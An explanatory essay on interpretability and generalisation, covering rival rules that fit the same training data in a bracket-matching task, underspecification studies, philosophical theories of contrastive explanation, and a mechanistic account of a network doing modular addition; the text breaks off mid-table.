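# Explaining why a trained model follows one rule rather than another that fits its training data

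## When training data fit more than one rule

A trained neural network gives an answer to any input of the right format, including inputs quite unlike those it trained on. The rule that best describes all these answers is the network's generalisation rule. Usually several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers to other inputs, and the network ends up following one of them. One aim of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, is to explain why the network follows that rule rather than another.

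A task about brackets shows the problem in a very simple form. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small networks to read a string of opening and closing brackets and to answer True or False. Write *o(j)* for the number of opening brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string, *c(j)* for the number of closing brackets among them, and *n* for the length of the string. Two rules then matter:

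- EQUAL-COUNT answers True when *o(n)* = *c(n)*, that is, when the string has as many opening as closing brackets, in whatever order.
- NESTED answers True when *o(n)* = *c(n)* and also *o(j)* ≥ *c(j)* for every *j* from 1 to *n*. Reading from the left, one never meets more closing than opening brackets.

NESTED is the usual rule for brackets in punctuation and computer code, where each closing bracket must match an earlier opening bracket. EQUAL-COUNT accepts every string that NESTED accepts, so the two rules differ only on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order.

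| String | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()` | True | True | yes |
| `(())` | True | True | yes |
| `((` | False | False | yes |
| `()))` | False | False | yes |
| `)(` | True | False | no |
| `())(` | True | False | no |

A separating input is one on which two rules give different answers. For EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, the shortest is `)(`. Li and colleagues left all separating strings out of training. Half of their training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so every label was correct under either rule. A random sample of bracket strings would have included separating strings, and their labels would have ruled out one of the rules. Of the 184,756 strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets, for example, only one in eleven is nested, and the rest separate the rules. Without such strings in the data, EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED are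 rival rules, meaning that both fit all of it.

### Why a good test score does not settle it

Developers usually check a trained network on held-out data, examples that they set aside before training. If the network had merely memorised its training examples, it would do badly on these. But held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data (they are in-distribution, in the jargon), and they therefore have the same gaps. For any two rules *f* and *g*, the accuracies on a test can differ by at most the share of test inputs on which the rules disagree:

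|accuracy(*f*) − accuracy(*g*)| ≤ P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*))

In the bracket task, the two rules agree on every held-out input, so both score 100%. If they disagreed on one held-out input in a thousand, their scores would differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice. The difference between the rules shows up only out-of-distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. All 270 networks that Li and colleagues trained reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings, yet some answered True to every separating string and a few answered False to every one.

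Testing on separating inputs, where the two rules give different answers, works for brackets because the rival rule is known and strings like `)(` are easy to write. For a model that reads English, somebody has to think of the rival rule first. Passing the test also rules out only that one rival. A rule that agrees with NESTED on strings of up to 40 brackets, the longest in this experiment, but answers False to everything longer would also pass, and it fits all the data.

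Philosophers know this last kind of rule from Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1955). Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to a thing if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. If every emerald examined before *t* is green, every one is also grue, so the same evidence supports two incompatible predictions about the first emerald examined after *t*. The date in its definition is not enough to rule out "grue", because for a speaker who starts with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", "green" is the word that needs a date (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*). Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, since people have relied on it in far more past predictions. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the symmetry between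 the two words undoes the novel part of the riddle, but he accepts the older point that a past pattern may continue in many ways. The bracket case depends only on that older point. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the riddle to deep learning through the philosopher W. V. Quine's reply to it. Quine thought that evolution had shaped people to find some similarities natural and useful. A network that starts from random numbers has no such evolutionary history, and there is no guarantee that it will extend a pattern as a person would.

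### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The bracket networks have between 53,000 and 153,000 of them. Training starts from random weights, runs some examples through the network, computes a measure of error called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps are repeated with more examples many thousands of times, and the network ends up following a rule that nobody wrote.

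The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Some patterns of activation encode a fact about the input, for example that a closing bracket has come too early. Such a pattern is called a representation of that fact.

The bracket networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer holds a set of activations for each input symbol and updates them layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. For a given position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to the symbols it can draw on, say 0.7 to one bracket and 0.3 to another, and brings in information from each in that proportion. The bracket networks produce their answer at a marker placed after the last bracket, so a researcher can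 check the weights for that marker to see which brackets each head draws on.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's parameters as implementing an algorithm, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. A part that carries out an identifiable step is called a circuit. A circuit might consist of one attention head that finds misplaced closing brackets and later arithmetic that turns the finding into the answer False. Researchers often check a proposed circuit by ablation, which means disabling a component, or flattening its activity, and seeing how the output changes.

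Some features of training can affect which rule a model learns even though they add no information about the task. One is the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce networks with different weights and possibly different rules. Another is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that weights that do little to lower the loss fade towards zero. The number of layers also matters. Inductive bias is the general name for whatever leads a training procedure to one rule among those that fit the data equally well.

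Most practical models also go through more than one stage of training. Pretraining uses a large, general body of data. Fine-tuning then starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Either stage may influence the final rule.

### Two studies that made the problem concrete

Around 2020 two groups showed that all this happens with realistic data, where nobody has removed the separating inputs on purpose.

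D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Their simplest example has no neural network in it. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. Early on, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections *I* follows

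d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − 1/*D*) *I*

and so the early case counts reveal the difference β − 1/*D* and nothing else about the two parameters. Take β = 0.5 with *D* = 4, and β = 0.3 with *D* = 20. Both give growth of 0.25 per day and fit the early data equally well. Run the full model forward, though, and about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in one case and about 54% in the other. D'Amour and colleagues show fitted curves whose peaks lie orders of magnitude apart. Which curve the fitting procedure returned depended on the value of *D* from which it happened to start.

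They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate model for those images had to use it, and a second training run should show the same fault. Under underspecification, a second run may show a different fault or none. This suggests testing for underspecification by retraining with new seeds and checking which results change. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

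In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) looked for a specific rival rule. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run used the same pretrained BERT and the same examples, and the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

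A model can do well on MNLI by attending to syntax or by using a shortcut, which is to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. The shortcut fails on a pair like "The judge thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the judge". A test set called HANS contains many such pairs. The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, but between 5% and 55% on the HANS examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer. The range was 0% to 66.2% for pairs that swap subject and object, and 4% to 76% for one type of sentence with a prepositional phrase.

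Guessing would give 50% on HANS, so even the best model, which scored 55% on the overlap examples, had not mastered syntax. The models relied on the shortcut to different degrees rather than splitting cleanly between two rules. The training data was also not perfectly ambiguous, since MNLI's held-out examples include at least a few on which the shortcut fails, though these are too rare to change the overall score much.

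On passive sentences ("The nurse was thanked by the judge", followed by "The nurse thanked the judge"), no model scored above 4%. The seed made almost no difference, and all 100 runs went wrong in the same way. So even when the training data barely separate the possible rules, the inductive bias is sometimes strong enough to give the same outcome every time. To find the other rules, one would then have to look for ones that no run produced.

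McCoy and colleagues suggest that the models vary because training can end at many different weight settings with about the same loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that fits this explanation. Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 models by basin, a region of weight settings within which one can move from model to model without the loss rising much. The groups were essentially the same as those found by sorting the models by their score on the overlap examples. The difference in behaviour therefore corresponds to a difference in the weights, though knowing which basin a model is in does not by itself show what the model computes.

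D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the pretraining, fine-tuning each of five pretrained copies 20 times. Scores on one standard MNLI test fell between 83.4% and 84.4%, but HANS scores again varied widely, both between copies and among fine-tunings of the same copy. The rank correlation between standard accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with an interval that included zero, so picking the model with the best standard score would not have helped to find one that handled syntax better.

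These studies showed, almost entirely by comparing networks' answers, that the outcome varies. Explaining why a particular network follows NESTED when EQUAL-COUNT fitted its training data just as well is a further task, and researchers disagree about what such an explanation should look like. One view is that it should be contrastive, answering "why this rule rather than that named rival?" by citing whatever makes the difference between the two. Another is that it should be absolute, a full account of the rule the network has learned and how its parts compute it, without reference to any rival. A third is that the explanation lies in the training process, in whatever favoured this rule over the others that fitted the data.

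## The case for explaining a learned rule against a named rival

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The philosopher Khalifa points out that we need one answer to explain why Jane did well in chemistry when John did not, and a different one to explain why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. On the contrastive view, the question "Why does this network follow NESTED?" is incomplete until somebody names a rival rule as the foil.

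### Contrast classes and the difference condition

Bas van Fraassen gave an early formal version of this idea in his book *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he takes a why-question to have three parts:

- the topic *P*, which the questioner assumes to be true;
- the contrast class *X*, a set of alternatives to *P*;
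- the relevance relation *R*, the kind of link that an answer must have to the topic and its alternatives.

An answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Both *P* and *A* must be true, the alternatives must be false, and *A* must favour *P* over them by making it more probable. Van Fraassen's example is "Why is this conductor warped?" The questioner may want to know why this conductor is warped when another one is straight, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. The relevance relation can also vary. An engineer might want to know what caused the warping, or what purpose the shape serves in a power station.

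Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that nothing in this account restricts *R*. One could define a relation of "astral influence" and then explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules such relations out, but then current science, much more than his theory, determines what counts as an explanation. For neural networks, the obvious restriction is to causal relations. Another worry is that the contrast class depends on the questioner's interests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, older theories of explanation can accept this, because those interests only determine which question is being asked. Whether a given cause answers that question can still be a matter of fact.

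Peter Lipton's difference condition, from 1990, says what sort of cause will do. In the form in which Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, gives it, to explain why *P* rather than *Q* one must cite a causal difference between *P* and not-*Q*. The difference consists of a cause of *P* together with the absence of a corresponding event from the history of not-*Q*. In symbols, with → for "causes":

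*c* → *P* and *c′* → *Q*, where *c* ∈ *H*(*P*) and *c′* ∉ *H*(not-*Q*)

Here *H*(*P*) is the actual history of *P*, *H*(not-*Q*) is the actual history of not-*Q*, and *c′* is the event that corresponds to *c*.

Suppose Jane and John had the same excellent chemistry teacher, but only Jane did the weekly problem sets. The problem sets helped cause her good mark, and nothing in John's history corresponds to them, so they explain why she did well and he did not. The teacher also helped cause her mark but doesn't explain this contrast, because John had the same teacher. Now suppose the foil is biology, where Jane also did the problem sets but had a poor teacher. The chemistry teacher now explains the contrast and the problem sets do not, although the causes of her chemistry mark have not changed.

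David Lewis had proposed a slightly different test, in which an explanation cites a cause of *P* that would not have been a cause of *Q* had *Q* occurred. He wrote that he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton supposes that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still not have been a cause of going to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test, but it no longer explains the choice. It fails the difference condition because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it. A network might likewise contain the machinery for two rival rules, and pointing to the machinery for the rule it follows would then not explain why it follows that rule rather than the other.

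Miller, a computer scientist, translated Lipton's condition into structural causal models. Such a model is a set of equations, each of which states how one variable depends on others, so that one can work out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value. An answer in Miller's version pairs two settings of the same variables: the values that helped to bring about the fact, and the different values that go with the foil. He also distinguishes two types of question. A counterfactual question has the form "Why *P* rather than *Q*?", where *Q* is hypothetical. A bi-factual question has the form "Why *P* here but *Q* there?", where both things really happened, in different situations. (An earlier version of the paper called them alternative and congruent questions.)

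Miller's example is a program that labels a photograph as a crow. An explanation of why it chose "crow" instead of "magpie" should leave out the beak, feathers and wings, which both birds have, and mention the white colouring that a magpie would show. Asking why the program labelled this photograph a crow and yesterday's photograph a magpie is a bi-factual question. When Miller wrote, he knew of no work in explainable AI that answered bi-factual questions.

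### Three questions about a learned rule

All of these theories concern single events and decisions, such as a mark in chemistry, a trip to Melbourne or a label for a photograph. Applying them to a generalisation rule, which covers very many inputs, goes beyond their original use. Unlike a trip, which has one history, a network that follows NESTED has two: the computation that leads from a string to an answer, and the training that produced the weights. In van Fraassen's terms, changing the relevance relation changes the question, even if the topic and the contrast class stay the same. "Why NESTED rather than EQUAL-COUNT?" therefore covers at least three questions.

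One question is why this network answers by NESTED rather than EQUAL-COUNT on an input where the rules disagree, such as `)(`. NESTED gives False and EQUAL-COUNT gives True, so we need to explain why the network answered False rather than True. The explanation lies in its activations, where perhaps an attention head has detected the early closing bracket. The network presumably also compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, but it would have to do that under either rule, so the comparison doesn't explain the difference. The foil, answering True, is hypothetical, but the string `()` can serve as a real stand-in because it contains the same symbols and the network answers True to it.

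Someone else may want to know why training led to NESTED rather than EQUAL-COUNT. The attention head doesn't explain this, because its presence is part of what needs explaining. The training labels don't explain it either, because they were correct under both rules and would also have been among the causes if the network had learned EQUAL-COUNT. The number of layers, the weight decay or the starting weights could explain it. Suppose the network learned NESTED with weight decay but would have learned EQUAL-COUNT without it. Weight decay would then explain the contrast.

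Finally, one can ask the bi-factual question of why one run learned NESTED and another learned EQUAL-COUNT. If both runs used the same weight decay, weight decay cannot explain the difference, even if it explains why training led to NESTED. In McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tunings of BERT, for example, only the seed differed, so any answer has to start with the seed.

The comparison between two runs fits Lipton's condition best. As Lipton admits, the condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer for which the temperature did not rise. Lipton suggests that people get round this by using one case as a stand-in for another. A doctor who asks why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, would ideally compare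 Smith with a Smith who stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that, so the doctor uses Jones, which holds fixed everything the two men have in common, including similarities no one has noticed.

Researchers who train networks can make a closer comparison than the doctor can. They can repeat a run with the same seed and change one setting, which comes close to comparing Smith with himself. But sometimes no run shows the other outcome. All 100 BERT models failed on the passive sentences, so there was no successful model to compare them with. The foil remains hypothetical until somebody changes the training enough to produce a model that succeeds.

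Two of the problems Lipton leaves open are harder for networks than for people. He does not say how to decide which event in one history corresponds to which event in the other. With Smith and Jones this is usually obvious. Two networks trained from different starting weights may have the same number of heads, but the second head in one need not do the same job as the second head in the other, so it can be unclear what is missing from the EQUAL-COUNT network. He also leaves open what to say when there are many differences at once, and two such networks typically differ in nearly all of their tens of thousands of weights. The answer "This run used seed 7 and that one used seed 12" technically satisfies Lipton's condition, but the questioner learns almost nothing from it. A useful answer has to identify a difference at a coarser level, and Lipton's condition does not specify which level.

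### Contrastive projection

The first attempts to apply this philosophy to language-processing networks explained individual decisions. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) starts with an example in which a model reads a letter and must answer how Ann is travelling. To explain why the model chose "by train" rather than "on foot", a person would point to the line about meeting her at the train station. The method searches for small edits to the text that change the model's answer to the contrasting one.

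Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, worked on the internal representation instead. Their method applies to any classifier whose last step is linear, which is the usual design. By that step the network has turned the input into a list of numbers **h**, its hidden representation. Each label *i* has its own list of weights **w**ᵢ, and its score is the product **w**ᵢ·**h**. Call the label that the model chose the fact and some other label the foil. Then

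score(fact) − score(foil) = **u**·**h**, where **u** = **w**(fact) − **w**(foil)

The model prefers the fact to the foil exactly when **u**·**h** is positive. Any part of **h** at right angles to **u** adds the same amount to both scores and so cannot affect the choice between them. The method removes that part by projecting **h** onto the direction of **u**:

*C*(**h**) = (**uu**ᵀ / **u**ᵀ**u**) **h**

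In a small example with invented numbers, **h** is (1, 5), the weights for False are (2, 1) and the weights for True are (0, 1). False scores 2×1 + 1×5 = 7 and True scores 0×1 + 1×5 = 5. The direction **u** is (2, 0), and the projection of **h** onto it is (1, 0), which changes the scores to 2 and 0. The projection keeps False's lead of 2 and removes the 5 points that both labels got from the second number, so it applies the difference condition by algebra.

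To find out whether a particular feature of the input matters to the contrast, Jacovi and colleagues remove the feature, apply the projection, and measure the change in the model's relative preference:

δ = *p*(fact) / [*p*(fact) + *p*(foil)] − *q*(fact) / [*q*(fact) + *q*(foil)]

Here *p* and *q* are the model's probabilities before and after the intervention. The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means the feature made little difference to the choice between these two labels.

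They first tested the method on a model whose training data contained artificial tokens they had inserted to reveal the label, and it correctly ranked those tokens highest. They then studied RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, the sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues had used. They erased every linear trace of word overlap from the hidden representation. For negation, two of them rewrote sentences by hand to include a negative word without changing the meaning. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa to guess which of 27 professions a short biography describes, and erased linear traces of the person's gender.

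| Feature | Fact | Foil | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | follows | neither | 0.433 |
| Word overlap | follows | contradicts | 0.006 |
| Negation | contradicts | follows | 0.195 |
| Negation | contradicts | neither | 0.051 |
| Gender | paralegal | attorney | 0.804 |
| Gender | professor | teacher | 0.225 |
| Gender | nurse | physician | 0.084 |

Researchers already knew that such models rely on word overlap. The new finding was that overlap helps this model choose "follows" over "neither" but does almost nothing to help it choose "follows" over "contradicts". This fits the model's predictions for pairs with complete overlap, of which it labelled 64.4% "follows", 29.2% "contradicts" and only 6.3% "neither". In the biographies, the effect of names and pronouns on the model's preference for "paralegal" depended even more sharply on the alternative. Only 9% of the paralegals in the data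 are men, against 62% of the attorneys. When Jacovi and colleagues masked names and pronouns, the preference for "paralegal" over "attorney" fell by about 10.5 percentage points on average, while the preference for "paralegal" over "composer" fell by 0.02.

Models can often guess the MNLI label from the second sentence alone, but the information that makes this possible had almost no contrastive effect on the RoBERTa model (−0.005 against one foil and −0.031 against the other). Jacovi and colleagues note that a null result like this supports only a narrow conclusion, because their method erases only linear traces of a feature, and only at the last layer. An earlier layer may already have used the feature.

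These experiments have a more basic limit in showing which rule a model has learned, because the fact and the foil are labels rather than rules. A bracket network that follows NESTED and one that follows EQUAL-COUNT both choose between True and False, and on most strings they choose the same label. The projection helps distinguish the rules only when someone applies it to a separating input. The overlap result comes from ordinary MNLI pairs, on which the shortcut and proper syntax mostly agree. It is good evidence that overlap influences the model, but it doesn't show how the model would answer the pairs in HANS.

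### Contrasts between words in language models

A language model that generates text chooses each word from tens of thousands of candidates, so "Why this word?" is an even vaguer question than "Why this label?" In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give GPT-2 the beginning "Can you stop the dog from", which it continues with "barking". Standard attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the input words, usually give most of it to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which is not very informative because it could precede almost any verb ending in "-ing". Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", or "barking" instead of "walking", gives more specific answers, and the two answers can differ. Dogs walk but rarely cry, so one would expect "dog" to matter for the contrast with "crying",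 while the contrast with "walking" must depend on something else.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) calculates how much each input token (a word or piece of a word) contributes, through the model's layers, to the difference in score between the chosen word and the foil. The models ranged from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks included choosing a pronoun that agrees with an earlier noun and completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". For each task, the experimenters knew from the grammar which tokens should determine the answer, and they scored each explanation by the position of the highest-ranked of these tokens. First place scores 1, and fourth place scores ¼.

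This is a reasonable way to compare attribution methods on sentences where the model probably uses the grammar, but it would be a poor way to discover which rule a model has learned, because it assumes the model learned the grammatical rule. If a model relied on a shortcut, an accurate explanation would rank the shortcut's cues highest and score badly as a result. As in the earlier work, the facts and foils are single outputs. The techniques subtract what two outputs have in common, but someone still has to choose inputs on which the outputs correspond to rival rules.

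### What the contrast buys

A contrastive question is easier to answer because the answer leaves out everything the network would do under either rule. A bracket network would do most of the same things under NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT, such as reading symbols, keeping track of positions and comparing totals. Lipton describes the benefit as "sufficiency on the cheap". Ideally, an explanation of an event would list enough conditions to guarantee it, but such lists are practically impossible to complete for real events. Stating what made the difference, against a background that the fact and the foil share, provides something close to a guarantee without having to describe the background.

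Naming a foil also makes the question definite. As Lipton points out, a runner might have lost a race in so many ways that it is hard to say what would have been different if he had lost. It is much easier to say what would have been different if he had lost to one particular rival. The same difficulty arises with rules, where we can count the alternatives. Six strings of four brackets have equal numbers of each kind, and four of the six are not nested. The training data included none of those four, so a rule could answer True or False to each, and 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the data for strings of this length. For strings of ten opening and ten closing brackets, the number is 2 to the power 167,960. Explaining why the model follows NESTED rather than any other rule would require a comparison with all of these, but naming EQUAL-COUNT as the foil reduces the task to one comparison.

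Explaining a model's rule against a named rival is useful to someone who wants to repair the model mainly because it identifies something to change. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that he is given a complete explanation. Many of the causes listed are also causes of the car's running at all, and removing one of those would leave him with a car that does not start. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally would identify the fault. Similarly, someone with a complete description of an EQUAL-COUNT network might disable the comparison of totals, and the network would then fail on ordinary strings too. The contrast with NESTED shows that the network lacks a check on order.

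The right change depends on which of the three questions we have answered. Knowing how the network computes its answer to `)(` suggests a change to its components. Knowing why training led to one rule suggests a change to the training set-up, and knowing why two runs differed might only suggest keeping the better run. This assumes that the network follows one of the two named rules.

So far there is more argument than evidence for the practical benefit. Jacovi and colleagues applied their method to a model's mistakes. They took the wrong label as the fact and the correct label as the foil, then picked out the word or pair of words that mattered most to the contrast. They show a handful of examples and do not report repairing a model. In most of the examples, the method picked out the same word without a foil as it did with one of the foils, usually the correct label. They suggest that explanations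 that mention no foil may have an unstated one built in. If so, naming it at least prevents the reader from assuming a different one.

### Does "rather than" mean more than "and not"?

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why *P* rather than *Q*?" means only "Why *P* and not *Q*?", which is an ordinary why-question about a slightly longer statement. This would undercut the contrastive view of generalisation. NESTED gives False for `)(` and EQUAL-COUNT gives True, so a network that follows NESTED cannot also follow EQUAL-COUNT. Adding "and not EQUAL-COUNT" to "NESTED" therefore adds nothing, and the only explanation left to give would be an absolute explanation of why the network follows NESTED.

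According to Miller, Lipton replies that the two questions require different amounts of explanation. Explaining "*P* and not *Q*" requires explaining both *P* and not-*Q*. For a barn that burned down, that would mean fully explaining the fire, including the role of oxygen, and also explaining why barns do not normally burn down. But someone who asks why the barn burned down rather than staying up wants to hear about the dropped cigarette.

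Lipton also has an argument that answers the problem of incompatible rules. Suppose Johnson, who runs unusually well in thin air, won a race at high altitude. The altitude explains why he won rather than Christie, who doesn't run unusually well in thin air, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is just as good at altitude as Johnson. Yet Johnson's victory ruled out a victory by either of them. If explaining a contrast only required explaining the fact and noting that it excludes the foil, any explanation that worked against Christie would also work against Williams.

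The same argument can be made about the bracket task. Let FIRST-OPEN be the rule that returns True when a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and begins with an opening bracket. This rule fits all the training data, because every training string with equal numbers was nested and therefore began with an opening bracket.

| String | EQUAL-COUNT | FIRST-OPEN | NESTED |
|---|---|---|---|
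| `(())` | True | True | True |
| `)(` | True | False | False |
| `())(` | True | True | False |

Suppose a network follows NESTED using two components, one that detects a closing bracket at the start of a string and one that detects a misplaced closing bracket later on. The first component explains why the network gives NESTED's answer to `)(` rather than EQUAL-COUNT's. It cannot explain why the network follows NESTED rather than FIRST-OPEN, because a network that followed FIRST-OPEN would need the same check. Explaining that contrast requires the second component. Following NESTED excludes both rivals equally, so Temple's version of the question cannot capture this difference.

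A defender of absolute explanation could answer that a full description of the network would mention both components, so the answer to either contrast could be read from it. Lipton doubts that explanations offered as complete usually contain what a new contrast requires. A textbook derivation of why the mercury rose in a thermometer explains why it rose rather than fell, but it normally assumes that the glass stayed whole, so it does not explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass. This doubt is about the explanations people actually give, and it would not apply to a description that really was complete. Even with such a description, somebody would have to name FIRST-OPEN before anyone could tell which of the two components matters. Lipton's argument therefore establishes that the contrastive question is a separate question with its own answer, but not that researchers can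 find that answer without first working out most of what the network does. In the example, they would need to have found both components before they could choose between them.

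## The case for describing the learned rule in full

Defenders of absolute explanation would first work out what a network's components do and then compare rival rules. They argue that how a network computes its answers does not depend on which rival rule the questioner has in mind. A full description of the computation should therefore let us answer even questions about rivals that nobody has thought of yet.

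A third rule agrees with NESTED on strings of up to 40 brackets and answers False to anything longer. Explaining why a network follows NESTED rather than EQUAL-COUNT doesn't rule out this third rule. With a full description, someone could check whether any part of the network responds to length.

### What counts as a full description

Sharkey and colleagues say that understanding how a network makes decisions means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. In their account, earlier interpretability researchers mostly asked why a model had made a particular decision. As models began to generalise more widely, some started asking how a model solves a whole class of problems. They break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals.

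Researchers could instead start with a list of human concepts and look for each one in the network. Sharkey and colleagues also discuss this approach but warn that networks often solve problems in ways people would not guess. For example, image classifiers have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The same worry applies to contrastive explanation, because a researcher who can think only of familiar rival rules may miss the one that matters.

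Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the absolute view its most careful definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic, in their sense, if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling methods around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist in the network and are not just convenient fictions.
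- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from input to output without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so an experiment could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. Suppose a network follows NESTED. One program that computes NESTED keeps a running total, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and answers False if the total ever drops below zero or doesn't end at zero. Another program repeatedly deletes any `()` it finds and answers True if nothing is left. Both give the right answer for every string, so both are behaviourally faithful to the network. To be explanatorily faithful, a program must also match the network's intermediate activations at each layer, and at most one of these two is likely to do that.

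Explanatory faithfulness is defined relative to a particular range of inputs. A description that matches a network's activations on ordinary strings might fail on strange ones if those activate other parts of the network. Anyone using a description to answer questions about generalisation must therefore show that it holds on the inputs where the rules disagree, or find a reason in the weights to think that it carries over to them.

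It is also unclear what "full" should mean. A network's weights are in one sense already a full description, since they let us compute the output for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to explain why this is not enough. The weights and the arithmetic belong to the level of implementation, but we also want to know the algorithm (its steps and the representations they work on) and the overall task it performs. A description of the algorithm is useful because it is much shorter than the list of weights, but a shorter description normally leaves something out.

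How much a description of the rule may leave out depends on what we want it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system wants more detail than someone who wants to steer a chatbot roughly in the right direction. The absolute view therefore still depends on the questioner's interests, but they now determine the level of detail rather than the choice of foil. Its defenders can still say that, at any given level of detail, a description is either true of the network or not.

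### A network that adds by rotation

The best-known attempt at a full description concerns a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 20 gives 7 because 120 is 7 past a full turn.

Both numbers run from 0 to 112, which gives 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. Training used 30% of these, or about 3,830. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

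Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network adds. It does this by turning numbers into angles, in the following steps.

1. Choose a whole number *k*, called a frequency, and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network's first set of weights turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle *wa*. It does the same for *b*.

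2. The attention heads and the layer of 512 neurons after them combine the two points, using the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

This gives the point at angle *w*(*a* + *b*). Adding 113 to the sum moves the point around the circle a whole number of times, back to the same place, so the sum needs no separate reduction modulo 113.

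3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For a given *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers, so the network only has to multiply the results of the previous step by constants and add them.

4. The network does all this at five frequencies and adds up the results.

The score for each possible answer is then approximately

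score(*c*) ≈ Σ α*ₖ* cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), summed over *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

where each α*ₖ* is a positive constant. The network gives the answer with the highest score. When *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. The next table shows the calculation for 100 + 20, with all the constants set to 1 for simplicity.

| Answer *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Score |
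|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
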